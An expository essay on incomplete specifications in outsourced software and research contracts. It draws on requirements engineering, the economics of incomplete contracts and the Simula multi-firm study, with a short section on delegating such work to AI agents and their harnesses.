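# Incomplete specifications in outsourced software and research contracts, and what they imply for delegating work to AI

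## What a specification leaves out

Organisations often pay outsiders to write their software or carry out their research. The organisation is the client, and the outsider, which may be a firm, a freelancer or a university laboratory, is the contractor. The client writes a specification, a document that states what it wants delivered and under what restrictions. The contractor uses the specification to set a price and to guide the work, and if the two sides later have a dispute, a court or arbitrator will start from the same document.

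No specification is complete. Each has gaps, which are points the client would want settled but the specification omits or leaves ambiguous. Gaps also occur in work done inside an organisation, but they tend to do less harm there because an employee can easily ask what a manager meant and has probably learned how the office works. An outside contractor starts without this client-specific knowledge of procedures, systems and purposes, so it has to rely on the specification and the answers to whatever questions it thinks to ask.

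Suppose a medical clinic loses money on missed appointments and orders a reminder program from a small software firm. The main sentence of the specification is: "The program shall send each patient a friendly text message the day before the appointment." A programmer could have a version running within a week. But the sentence leaves out how to handle Monday appointments, patients who have died and phones that a whole family shares, and how to test whether a message is "friendly".

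### How a program can meet its specification and still fail

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, recording and checking what a system must do. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a textbook chapter, distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A requirement is something the client wants to be true in the world. The clinic, for example, wants patients to turn up, or to cancel early enough for someone else to take the slot. A domain property is true whether or not anyone builds the program, such as the fact that patients carry their phones with them. A specification describes what the program does at its boundary with the world, and it can mention only what the program can detect or cause. In the clinic's specification, the program looks up the next day's appointments each morning, reads the phone number in each patient's record and sends a text.

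The program can read a phone number in a database, but it cannot detect who answers the phone, or whether the patient is alive unless somebody has entered the death in a field the program reads. Meeting the specification therefore meets the requirement only if certain domain properties hold: the number belongs only to the patient, the patient is living, and someone at the clinic answers when the patient rings to cancel. If any of these is false, the clinic does not get what it wanted, even though the program satisfies its specification exactly.

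Easterbrook gives the example of a door that opens to a password. The system works in an office where staff keep their passwords secret, but fails in a care home where residents share theirs because they cannot remember them. The software is the same in both buildings, so a contractor who knew only the office would see no fault in it. Easterbrook takes the distinction between a program and its environment from the software theorist Michael Jackson. Jackson's co-author Pamela Zave goes further and holds that only the environment matters for requirements.

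Ordinary testing is a weak defence against gaps in a specification, because a test based on the specification has the same gaps. A tester who works from the clinic's sentence will create an appointment for Wednesday, see a text go out on Tuesday and pass the program. Easterbrook calls checking a program against its specification verification, and uses validation for checking whether the people involved found the right requirements and domain properties.

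### Four kinds of gap

Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the situation. Neither the practice manager who wrote the clinic's specification nor the programmer who read it considered that a father and his teenage daughter might have the same phone number on file, so a reminder of her confidential appointment appears on his phone. According to *Complexity and Contract*, a paper on the economics of contracts, the economist Oliver Williamson saw the impossibility of planning for every contingency as a fundamental reason that dealings between separate parties are costly. Delivery can also create new situations. Easterbrook points out that a new system changes the problem it was meant to solve, and that users who see an early version think of new things they want. Once the clinic's reminders go out, some patients reply to say they can't come, and nobody at the clinic reads the replies. A more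 experienced client might have foreseen this, but the clinic had never sent texts that patients could answer.

Clients also leave out things they find too obvious to write down. Everyone at the clinic knows not to send appointment reminders to patients who have died. When a patient dies, the receptionists type a D in front of the surname, and they clear out the future bookings at the end of the month. Every receptionist knows this, but the programmer sees a surname with a stray letter. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, includes the sensible question of whether the writer has stated all assumptions. The practice manager could answer yes in good faith because she has not noticed that she is assuming anything.

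Part of what clients fail to write down is tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. The rule about the letter D is easy to state once somebody asks for it. But a receptionist who can tell from a caller's voice that he will not turn up may be unable to explain how she knows. When the client cannot put the knowledge into words, the contractor has to infer it, and Hodgson (2004) observes in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* that this adds errors of inference to errors of interpretation.

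A third kind of gap is wording that can be read in two ways. "The day before" a Monday appointment is Sunday by the calendar but Friday by the clinic's working week. A patient who learns on Sunday that she must cancel will ring an empty office, and the slot will be lost. Each side may see only one reading and so have no reason to raise the matter. Hodgson tells of a British assistant at an American company who showed her boss a one-page document and was told to "post it". He meant on the notice board, but she mailed it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI developer Anthropic, likewise warns that two engineers can read the same specification and differ on how to handle unusual cases.

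Writers who follow NASA's checklist avoid phrases such as "as appropriate" and "and/or", which removes some ambiguity. Hodgson doubts that anyone can remove all of it. He argues that the meaning of every term in a contract depends on other terms, so even a description that covered every circumstance could be misunderstood.

The last kind is a term that the client can state but nobody can verify. "Friendly" is in the text, and both sides may understand it in much the same way. But if the clinic finds the delivered messages cold and the contractor disagrees, neither can prove the point. NASA's checklist lists unverifiable words that engineers should keep out of requirements, including "user-friendly", "easy", "adequate" and "fast". For NASA, a requirement is verifiable if a test or inspection could settle whether it was met. In the economics of contracts, one party must be able to prove it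 to a court or another outside judge, which can be harder. The receptionists may know that a message is brusque but have no evidence beyond their own opinion. The clinic could instead require things that anyone can count, such as the patient's first name and a limit of thirty words, but a curt message would meet those requirements too.

The same omission can be of different kinds in different clinics. If the practice manager had never considered that patients might die between booking and appointment, those deaths would be an unforeseen case. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one kind may do little for another. A contractor who spends a morning at the reception desk may learn about the letter D. A second reader, or a worked example that includes a Monday, can expose the two meanings of "the day before". The parties need a way to decide later about situations nobody has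 imagined. The clinic may do best to judge the tone of the messages from drafts before the program goes live.

Hodgson describes a trade-off between fuller instructions, which lower the risk of misreading but never remove it, and shorter ones, which take less time to write. Easterbrook thinks a detailed formal specification is easy to justify for a large safety-critical system but often not worthwhile elsewhere. A client who knows that something is unsettled can mark it in the specification. NASA's checklist recommends giving a best estimate, labelled as still to be resolved, with the name of the person who will resolve it and a date.

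### Who pays when a gap comes to light

The two common forms of contract make different parties pay for filling a gap in the specification. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the contractor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* (2010), a guide to US government purchasing, a contractor whose costs run over generally has to finish at a loss or default, unless the contract has a clause for adjusting the price. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours worked and expenses, and so bears the overrun. Procurement theory more often deals with the similar cost-plus contract, under which the client repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee.

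Suppose the software firm charges $100 an hour, of which $80 covers its costs, and expects the clinic's program to take 200 hours. At a fixed price of $20,000, it expects a profit of $4,000. Handling shared phones then turns out to take another 40 hours. If the firm has to do this work within the fixed price, its costs rise by $3,200 and its profit falls to $800. If the clinic pays by the hour, the bill rises by $4,000 and the firm earns $800 more than it expected. The fixed price gives the firm a reason to work fast and to read the specification narrowly, and hourly pay removes both reasons.

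US federal purchasing rules follow this reasoning. Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of those rules, makes fixed-price contracts the default and describes a firm fixed price as suitable when the specification is clearly defined and the parties can establish a fair price at the outset. It allows time-and-materials contracts only when nobody can accurately estimate the extent or duration of the work. Because these contracts offer "no positive profit incentive" to control costs, the government must supervise the contractor and set a ceiling price, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk. Under an executive order of April 2026, agencies must also justify most large contracts that are not fixed-price. The threshold for most civilian agencies is $10 million. Research and development contracts are exempt.

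But a fixed price covers only the work in the specification. When the clinic asks for separate treatment of shared phones, the firm can reply that this is new work, and the parties then need a change order. In ordinary commercial use, a change order is a change to the work that the parties agree on after signing, usually with a new price. US government usage is narrower. The Department of Energy's *Change Order* entry defines it as a written order to make a change without the contractor's consent, under a clause the contractor agreed to at signing. Part 43 of the *FAR Overhaul* separates such one-sided orders from modifications that both parties sign. The contractor must normally continue with the changed work, and the parties negotiate a price adjustment if they have not already done so.

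The federal rules also cover unwritten changes. Only an authorised contracting officer may change the contract for the government. A contractor who believes another official has in effect changed it must report this in writing, so that the government can confirm the change, countermand it or deny that there was one. Small clients seldom have such a procedure. For example, a clinic's receptionist might mention by phone that the program should of course skip patients who have died. The programmer agrees, and two months later the firm and the clinic disagree about whether that was a correction or extra work.

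### Ignorance and opportunism

Suppose the clinic finds after delivery that its reminders go to shared phones. The firm may never have known that patients share them. Or the programmer may have noticed in the first week that forty patients shared a number with someone else, and kept quiet because a change order after signing would bring in more money. The program is the same in both cases, but only the second is opportunism, a contractor's deliberate use of a gap for its own gain. Williamson calls the wider behaviour "self-interest seeking with guile".

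Hodgson follows an instruction through five stages to show that opportunism need explain only a small part of what goes wrong. The practice manager has an intention and puts it into a sentence, which is already a summary. The programmer interprets the sentence, then decides what to do in light of his own interests and opinions. The resulting program may not do what he planned. Meaning can shift at each of the four transitions, but opportunism can enter only between the programmer's interpretation and his decision. Even there, he may have an honest reason to depart from the instruction, such as a moral objection or a belief that it would harm the client.

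Williamson claimed that most complex forms of contract would vanish if there were no opportunism. He argued that some people will cheat and that a client cannot easily tell in advance which ones, so contracts must guard against everyone. Hodgson accepts that opportunism exists and may be widespread, but denies that it is needed to explain these contracts. Honest parties with different aims and understandings would still need supervision and a way to settle disputes. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, reaches a related conclusion by assuming that agents are honest and dutiful. With one exception, this assumption leads to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory of self-seeking agents. If that is right, a client cannot infer a contractor's motive from a disappointing result.

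The motive still matters to the client because it affects what will help. The threat of a penalty, or of losing the next contract, gives the silent programmer a reason to speak. It may also make an ignorant contractor ask more questions, but it won't help him know which ones to ask. A contractor makes a clarification request, a question to the client about missing or ambiguous information, only if he at least suspects that something is missing. A third contractor falls between these two. He half suspects a problem but guesses, because asking would take a day and his guess is probably right.

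### AI agents as contractors

Clients now also hand such work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to search files, run code or send messages. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context and runs its tool calls. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines an agent as a model embedded in a harness, and Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. Anthropic uses "scaffold" as another word for the harness, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from.

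The clinic's sentence would have the same gaps if the clinic gave it to an agent. Whether the agent could find out about the letter D would depend partly on whether the rule was written in the receptionists' handbook, and partly on whether the harness gave the model access to the handbook. Anthropic describes a similar gap in tests of coding agents. A task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic check looks in one particular place, so an agent that saves it elsewhere fails through no fault of its own. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests checking, among other behaviours, whether an agent with an underspecified instruction asks a clarifying question or guesses, and the clinic would want to know the same about its programmer.

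Economists have modelled gaps in contracts, and researchers in several fields have studied how such gaps affect projects done for others. Some of their findings about human contractors depend on the contractor's wish for profit, and it is unclear what in an AI agent would correspond to that. Others depend only on the contractor being an outsider who does not know how the client works, and these are more likely to hold for AI agents.

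## What contract theory says about gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation, in terms that a court or other enforcer can apply. Real contracts rarely come close. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which applies this theory to AI, gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Economists have tried to explain why people who can think ahead sign such contracts, and how the gaps harm them.

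### Why rational parties leave gaps

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts: a court may be unable to establish the facts on which a term depends, the parties may not foresee a situation or be able to describe it, or they may foresee it but find the term too costly to write. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) combines the first two: the parties often cannot describe future situations in enough detail for a court to tell afterwards which one occurred.

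Economists disagree about the main reason contracts have gaps. Williamson and his followers stress bounded rationality, the limits on what people can foresee and work out. The rival property-rights school uses gaps in contracts to explain ownership, but Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, points out that the school had no explicit theory of why those gaps exist.

An early model by Ronald Dye (1985) put a fixed cost on every situation that a contract mentions. Critics objected that a term can take very little effort to write once somebody has thought of it. The clinic could have added "do not text patients who have died" in less than a minute. The hard part is thinking of the term, and *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) models that effort. The parties start from a standard design that they know may be wrong for the buyer, but they don't know in what way. Before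 signing, they can put effort into finding out. They can therefore fail to foresee a situation that was foreseeable. For example, everybody knows that the price of oil may rise, yet two companies can sign a long contract without thinking to link their price to it.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that patients share phones in a way that makes the firm's standard reminder program wrong for the clinic. The wrong program is worth $10,000 less to the clinic than the right one. The right one would cost no more to build from the start, but altering the program after delivery costs the firm $2,000, so the alteration produces a net gain of $8,000. If the parties split that gain equally, the clinic pays the firm $6,000, which covers the $2,000 cost and the firm's $4,000 share.

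A clinic that discovers the problem before signing avoids the whole $6,000. Only $2,000 of that is a saving for the two parties together, since the other $4,000 would have passed from the clinic to the firm. So the clinic has a reason to spend more on thinking about the contract than the thinking is worth to the two of them together, and Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete. The clinic's gain is partly offset because a firm that expects to earn money from later changes will accept a lower price for the standard program, and a clinic that discovers the problem gives up this discount. But here the discount is at most $1,000, so the clinic still gains at least $5,000 from a discovery that saves the two parties $2,000. The result reverses when late changes cost nearly as much as they are worth, and the parties then think too little.

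Tirole's model also gives a reason why the programmer who notices the shared phones does not mention them. The firm cannot sell this discovery, because the clinic learns of the problem as soon as the firm describes it. If the firm says nothing, it collects its $4,000 later. Each party therefore tends to look for problems that would hurt itself, and the clinic cannot count on the more experienced firm to reveal the clinic's problems. In the model, the clinic also stops looking once it has signed, because the firm can then charge for any change.

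In Tirole's model, parties who expect to deal with each other again write less complete contracts because they have less to fear from later changes. A short specification may therefore reflect a good relationship rather than carelessness.

### How much to write down

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, connect the completeness of a specification with the form of the contract. They had private construction in mind, where the specification is the architect's or engineer's design. The buyer in their model chooses how complete a design to pay for. A fuller design costs more but makes it less likely that the parties will have to change the work after signing.

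The buyer also chooses the form of contract, such as fixed-price or cost-plus. A fixed price gives the contractor more reason to cut costs. But when the design turns out to be wrong, the two sides have to agree on a price for the change, and the contractor knows better than the buyer what it will cost. The bargaining takes time and can prevent a worthwhile change. Changes are easier under a cost-plus contract, because the buyer has already agreed to pay what the work costs.

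The type of contract and the completeness of the design depend on each other. A buyer with a fixed-price contract wants to avoid changes and will pay for a fuller design, while a buyer with a cost-plus contract can live with more gaps. For a simple project, a nearly complete design is cheap, so the buyer gets the savings of a fixed price with little risk of a dispute over changes. An equally complete design costs much more for a complex project, and at some point the buyer does better to accept the gaps and choose a contract that makes changes easy. Bajari and Tadelis therefore find that complex projects favour cost-plus contracts with less complete designs. An earlier version of the paper, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, applies the same model to the choice between buying a product and making it in house.

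As an invented example, suppose the clinic's project has 30 possible gaps, ranked from most to least likely to cause trouble. Gap k causes trouble with probability 0.5/k, which is 50% for the first gap, 25% for the second and 5% for the tenth. Closing a gap takes one hour of drafting. If an open gap causes trouble, the parties need 21 hours to renegotiate under a fixed-price contract, but only five under a time-and-materials contract, because the firm just records the extra work.

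Under the fixed price, leaving gap k open leads to an expected 21 × 0.5/k, or 10.5/k, hours of renegotiation. For the first ten gaps, this is more than the one hour it takes to draft a clause, so ten clauses are worth writing. Under time and materials, the expected renegotiation is 2.5/k hours, so only two are worth writing. The table gives the total hours of drafting and expected renegotiation for all 30 gaps.

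| Contract form | Hours if the client drafts 2 clauses | Hours if the client drafts 10 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 28.2 | 21.2 |
| Time and materials | 8.2 | 12.7 |

A client who writes a two-clause specification and then insists on a fixed price loses seven hours compared with the best fixed-price specification, while one who writes ten clauses and then pays by the hour loses about four and a half.

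The table overstates the advantage of time and materials because it leaves out the firm's incentive to work efficiently under a fixed price. With the best specification for each contract, the fixed price takes 13 hours more. If it also led the firm to save eight hours of work, time and materials would still be better by five hours. But if the project had only three possible gaps, a client with a fixed price would close all of them in three hours, while a client paying by the hour would close two and expect to spend 0.8 hours on the third. The difference would be a fraction of an hour, so saving eight hours would make the fixed price clearly better. This assumes that the saving is the same for both projects. If a complex project offered the firm more ways to save, the fixed price might be better there too.

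A model of this kind can show which considerations affect the choice and in which direction. When renegotiation takes longer, for instance, it is always worth writing more clauses. But the model alone cannot determine how many, because that depends on quantities it takes as given. If renegotiation under the fixed price took nine hours instead of 21, the client should write four clauses instead of ten. Such quantities have to come from records of real contracts. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, for example, estimate in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that the costs of adapting highway-paving contracts average about ten percent of the winning bid.

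### Who decides what the contract leaves open

When the parties find a gap in the contract, someone has to decide what happens. Economists use the term "residual control right" for the right to decide anything the contract does not settle. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on this right in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) dates the start of this work to the summer of 1983. Under the theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it. The most important asset in a software project is usually the source code, which programmers have to edit to change the program.

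Control matters because the parties have fewer alternatives after they sign than before. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) give the example of a wedding. Six months ahead, the bride's father can choose among many caterers, and each caterer among many weddings. A week ahead, either would find it very hard to replace the other. Similarly, the clinic could have hired any of a dozen firms at the start, but a year later only one of them knows the program. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses such a position to take part of the return on money the other has already spent.

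Suppose the firm owns the source code. The clinic could spend $6,000 organizing its patient records, and an improved version of the program would then save it $10,000. Together they would gain $4,000, ignoring the small cost of altering the program. But only the firm may alter the code, and it will ask for half of the $10,000. The clinic expects to spend $6,000 and get back $5,000, so it leaves the records as they are.

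The contract cannot easily solve this by making the firm pay half the cost of a good clean-up, because no court could judge whether the clinic had done it well. A lower price for the original program would not help either, since the clinic would get the discount whether or not it cleaned up the records. If the clinic owned the code, however, it could hire any programmer to make the change, so it would keep the full $10,000 and therefore spend the $6,000.

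The firm may have a similar decision to make, whether to spend $5,000 on a more general version of the code that could earn $8,000 from other clinics. If the clinic owns the code, it can demand half of these earnings in return for its permission. The firm would then earn less than it spent, so it will not make the investment. The parties therefore gain $4,000 if the clinic owns the code and $3,000 if the firm does, so they should give ownership to the clinic and adjust the price to reflect this. If the benefit from tidy records were small enough, the firm should own the code instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield state the general result that ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on joint profit. The same reasoning applies to the ownership of research results.

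In these models the parties always agree on the right change once they see they need it. The entire loss comes from preparations that nobody made, such as cleaning up the records, so it does not appear in a list of change orders or disputes. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, the loss comes from the renegotiation itself, where a client is much more likely to notice it.

### Can parties plan for what they cannot describe?

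In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole raised a serious objection to the ownership models. In those models, the clinic estimates what it will gain from tidying its records and decides on that basis whether to do it, even though it cannot yet describe the improved program. But if the parties can estimate their gains and losses, Maskin and Tirole argue, they can write a contract in terms of those and fill in the physical details later. The clinic and the firm would only need to agree how the price of any new feature will depend on its value to the clinic and its cost to the firm, which they could do without knowing in advance that the problem will concern shared phones.

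But a court cannot observe either figure, and each party may lie. Maskin describes a procedure that makes lying unprofitable. Suppose both sides know that a new feature is worth $9,000 to the clinic, but the clinic claims it is worth only $5,000, hoping for a lower price. The firm can challenge the claim. If it does, the clinic pays the firm a fine and must then either buy the feature for $7,000 or go without it and pay nothing more. The clinic would refuse to pay $7,000 if the feature were worth only $5,000 to it. Because the feature is worth $9,000, the clinic does better to buy it, which reveals the lie.

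If the clinic had told the truth and refused the feature, the firm would have paid a fine twice as large as the one it received. The firm therefore challenges only false claims, and the clinic, knowing this, gives the true value. A similar step keeps the firm honest about its costs. A suitable price formula can then use both figures to give each party the full return on its own preparations. Hold-up no longer deters either party from preparing, and they don't have to describe the feature when they sign the contract.

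Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. As Maskin explains, their argument and a similar one by Ilya Segal depend on renegotiation. The firm's double fine has to go to an outsider, because a lying clinic would refuse the $7,000 offer if doing so let it collect the fine. But just before the firm pays the outsider, both parties would rather cancel the fine and share the money. The clinic can foresee this and may again refuse the offer after lying, so the firm can no longer rely on a challenge to expose the lie. If the parties cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate, and the number of possible situations is large enough, such procedures leave them no better off than having no contract.

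Maskin answers that the parties could replace the double fine with a gamble, in which a coin toss decides whether the firm pays the clinic a large sum or the clinic pays the firm the same sum. The clinic gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to provoke the gamble, but a firm that dislikes risk will still want to avoid it. In theory, the repaired procedure works even if the parties can renegotiate.

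Maskin does not suggest that real contracts contain this procedure, although he sees a similar logic in auctions and options. He and Tirole also accept that the costs of foreseeing things and writing them down matter in practice. They object to the models' assumption that people forecast very well when they invest but poorly when they write contracts. One reply is that, in practice, people often forecast poorly in both cases. The practice manager who never thought about shared phones had no estimate of what they would cost her. Maskin concedes that parties may be unable to forecast their gains and losses as the argument requires, and that bounded rationality could better explain incomplete contracts. In 2002 he thought nobody had yet produced a useful model of bounded rationality, and Tirole's model of costly thinking was a later attempt.

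### Rewarding only what can be measured

A client who cannot verify everything it wants might try to pay for the part it can verify. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that this can make matters worse when a contractor has several tasks. In their example, recounted by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a school can easily measure test scores, but not whether pupils learn to solve problems creatively. If a teacher's pay depends on the scores, she will spend more time on test practice and less on everything else, so the school may do better to pay her a fixed salary. In a related example from George Baker and colleagues, a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics start telling customers to get repairs they don't need.

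Suppose the software firm has ten hours to divide between features, which the clinic can test, and conversations with the receptionists, which nobody can measure. For each task, the first five hours are worth $300 each to the clinic, and any further hours are worth $100 each. If the firm is paid a flat fee, it has no reason to neglect either task. If it spends five hours on each, the clinic gets $3,000 of value. If the clinic then adds a bonus for every feature that passes a test, the firm puts all ten hours into features, and the value falls to $2,000. Even if the firm works four extra hours on features to earn more bonuses, the clinic gets only $2,400 of value and has to pay the bonuses as well.

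The argument assumes that the tasks compete for the same hours. If programmers had to talk to the receptionists to pass the tests, a bonus for passing would encourage both. When the tasks do compete, a client may have good reason to weaken or omit a reward, even if it could state the condition exactly and prove whether the contractor had met it. For example, if the clinic replaces "friendly" with a limit of thirty words and pays for each message within the limit, the payment gives the firm a reason to keep messages short but no reason to make them friendly.

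### The letter and the spirit of a contract

By 2008 Hart and Moore had become dissatisfied with their earlier approach because they thought it relied too heavily on investments that a contract cannot cover. They also saw that it is hard to explain why authority or delegation matters if the parties always bargain their way to the best outcome. In *Contracts as Reference Points* they took from Williamson a distinction between perfunctory performance, which satisfies the letter of a contract, and consummate performance, which satisfies its spirit. A court can enforce only perfunctory performance. In the wedding example, a judge can find out whether the caterer brought food, but not how good the cake was.

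Hart and Moore assume that honouring the spirit of a contract costs a party about the same as following only its letter. People willingly honour the spirit if they feel they are getting what the contract entitles them to. If they feel short-changed, they hold back, which Hart and Moore call shading. A caterer, for example, may skimp on a cake's ingredients or refuse to discuss the hosts' last-minute worries. Buyers can shade too, by paying late or quibbling over details. When a contract permits more than one outcome, each side tends to feel entitled to the one that suits it best, so at least one is likely to be disappointed.

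Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to supply. The parties did not agree a price in advance, and they settle on $40. The buyer had hoped to pay nothing and feels cheated of $40, while the seller had hoped for $100 and feels cheated of $60. If each responds by shading, which inflicts 20 cents of harm on the other for every dollar of grievance, the seller loses $8 and the buyer loses $12, a total of $20. At a price of $70, the seller would lose $14 and the buyer $6, which is also $20. Bargaining over the price shifts the grievance from one party to the other without reducing the total. If they had fixed the price at the start, when each could compare it with what competitors offered, neither would have expected anything else and there would be no shading.

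A fixed price can prevent a worthwhile trade when circumstances change. Suppose that, at the time of trade, an item may be worth $9 to the buyer and cost the seller nothing to supply, be worth $20 and cost $10, or be worth $20 and cost nothing. Trade is worthwhile in all three cases, but no single price works for all of them, because the buyer won't pay more than $9 in the first case and the seller won't accept less than $10 in the second. A contract that allows any price from $9 to $10 makes trade possible in every case, but it leaves the parties a dollar to quarrel over in the third.

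With the same rate of shading, that quarrel destroys 20 cents of value, whereas a fixed price of $9 loses a trade worth $10 whenever the item costs $10 to supply. The fixed price is therefore better than the range only if the case that leads to a quarrel is more than 50 times as likely as the case in which supply costs $10. Other numbers would favour the fixed price more often. Hart and Moore predict that parties will fix the terms over which their interests conflict most, such as price, and leave more freedom over others, such as the product's features. Employment contracts often do this by setting a wage and letting the employer choose the tasks. A software contract with an agreed hourly rate and a loose list of features is similar.

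An honest disagreement over whether the agreed price covers shared phones can also lead to shading. Whatever the clinic and the firm settle on, one of them may feel cheated, and the programmer may stop mentioning small problems as he notices them.

Other models attribute poor performance to profit rather than grievance. In one reading of Tirole's model, the seller finds a cheaper way to meet the words of the contract, and the buyer has to pay extra to get what was intended. Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner (2008), in *Williamson Meets Hart*, similarly treat the risk that a partner will find loopholes as a cost of contracting. A client worried about loopholes should look for them before signing, but if poor performance comes from a feeling of unfair treatment, agreeing early on who pays for changes may achieve more.

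Hart and Moore admit that their assumptions about behaviour are strong. In 2008 they knew of no single experiment that supported their exact assumptions, though research on fairness and retaliation was broadly consistent with them. They also suggest that shading can represent other problems caused by a loose contract, such as haggling, so the model depends less on their account of people's feelings.

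### What law and custom supply

Legal scholars have long pointed out that a contract contains more than what the parties wrote down. Ian Macneil, for example, wrote in 1974 that "a promise made and a promise heard are two different things", and concluded that promises alone can never be a complete basis for dealing with the future. People also rely on implied terms, obligations that law or custom adds to the written ones.

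Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a worker who earns a fixed amount for every box she carries across a room. There was no vase in the room when she took the job, and her contract does not mention one. One day a vase stands in her path, and she walks around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear of it, and that she would feel ashamed. Her employer can rely on this when he hires her, so he does not have to list the objects she must not break. She can rely on implied terms too, such as that nobody will expect her to finish moving the boxes if he locks her out of the building.

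Implied terms save the parties much of the drafting that economic models count as a cost. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect a judge or arbitrator to know more later than they do now. This works only if the judge or arbitrator can find out what happened. Scott observes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did, and that legal enforcement is only one of several ways to make people keep their promises. The worker in the example avoids the vase partly because, even without a court, she cares about her reputation and would feel guilty about breaking it.

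Law and custom can also fill gaps only with what people in general, or people in a particular trade, already know. Any programmer would know that the clinic should not send appointment reminders to dead patients, even though the specification does not say so. But he would still need someone at the clinic to tell him what the letter D in front of a surname means.

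## One specification, several developers

Giving the same specification to several contractors and comparing what they charge and deliver can show how much it leaves open. Clients seldom do this, because they would have to pay for the same program several times. In 2003 Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian research institute, hired four firms to build the same system independently. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) covers the work from the bids to the finished systems, which stayed in use for two years.

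Simula wanted a web system to keep track of its software engineering department's empirical studies. Three people with no other direct part in the project wrote an 11-page specification, and Simula sent it to 81 consultancies operating in Norway. Thirty-five bid, all at a fixed price. None had worked with Simula before, and all thought the system well specified for its size. The document mainly described what the program had to do. It also indicated that the screens should resemble those of Simula's existing web system, but it gave less detail on how reliable or easy to change the program should be. The paper calls the buyer the "contractor", the reverse of the usual meaning.

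Simula excluded firms that were too small, had barely sketched a design, had given no usable plan, or wanted to adapt an existing product. Of the remaining eight, it chose the four that differed most in price. Each supplied a project manager and a team of two, with at least three years of programming education and three years of industrial experience. Sjøberg (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Process, Context and Outcome*, adds that the developers took programming and design tests, and that the teams' skills were not clearly related to how the projects turned out. The four teams worked at the same time and used the same programming language. A two-person Simula team acted as the client for all of them and used one issue-tracking system to keep its answers consistent.

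### How far apart the prices were

Anda and colleagues needed a single measure for outcomes as different as prices and defects. They divided the mean by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the mean, and called the result reproducibility. Bids that average €30,000 have a reproducibility of 1.5 if their standard deviation is €20,000, and 10 if it is €3,000. The researchers call anything below 2.5 low and anything from 7 upwards high, but they set these limits themselves, with no earlier work to go by. Wilson (2011), in a blog post about the study, points out that a low rating means the client could not have predicted the result, not that the result was poor.

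The 35 bids had a reproducibility of 1.5. The most expensive of the four chosen firms bid €69,000 and came down to €56,000 in negotiation. The lower price was still 6.4 times that of the cheapest firm, which must have charged about €8,750. Simula paid the four firms about €130,000 in total, so the other two cost roughly €65,000 between them.

Some of this spread came from what the firms had read earlier. According to Jørgensen and Carelius (2004), in *An empirical study of software project bidding*, 17 of the 35 firms had already given Simula a rough price for a smaller system, based on a brief and incomplete description. When all 35 bid on the full specification, those 17 asked for about 70% more on average than the rest. Jørgensen, in *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes* (2006), attributes this mainly to uncertainty, with firms adding too much to a price when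 a description is vague and taking off too little when a clearer one arrives. If that is right, a vague early description can raise the price even after the client has provided a full specification.

For comparison, Anda and colleagues looked at tenders for 279 Norwegian Public Roads Administration projects. Bids for the projects in the software's price range were more than three times as reproducible as the software bids. Reproducibility averaged 10.8 across all 279 projects and 16.7 for the six largest. The researchers suggest that civil engineering is a more mature discipline. But road builders may also be pricing an engineer's finished design, while the software firms had to sketch their own. Perceived risk may also explain the difference. *The Bidding Game*, an analysis of more than 5,000 construction tenders, treats the spread of bids as a sign of how much risk the bidders perceived.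 The comparison with roads cannot separate these explanations.

Simula found a similar spread outside Norway. Jørgensen invited 50 outsourcing firms to bid on a more demanding program with a 27-page specification, and 30 firms from 11 countries did. Their bids ranged from $2,000 to $37,000, with a reproducibility of 1.6. Excluding proposals of unacceptable quality raised the lowest bid only to $2,800, and no firm claimed to have ready-made components that would explain a low price.

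Jørgensen also randomly assigned the invited firms to bid first on either a reduced version of the program or the full one. For the full program, the firms that had started with the reduced version asked for an average of about $15,500, and the others about $12,600. A difference this large could easily arise by chance, but it is in the same direction as in the Norwegian tender.

Bid prices are only indirect evidence of gaps in a specification. Two firms may read a document the same way and still bid differently because one wants to enter a new market. Programmers also differ greatly in speed. Anda and colleagues calculated a reproducibility of 0.87 for the hours spent on 80 versions of one small program in various languages, which means the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Even among the Java versions, it was only 1.1. A client could therefore receive widely different bids for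 a program that it had described almost perfectly.

### What the firms delivered

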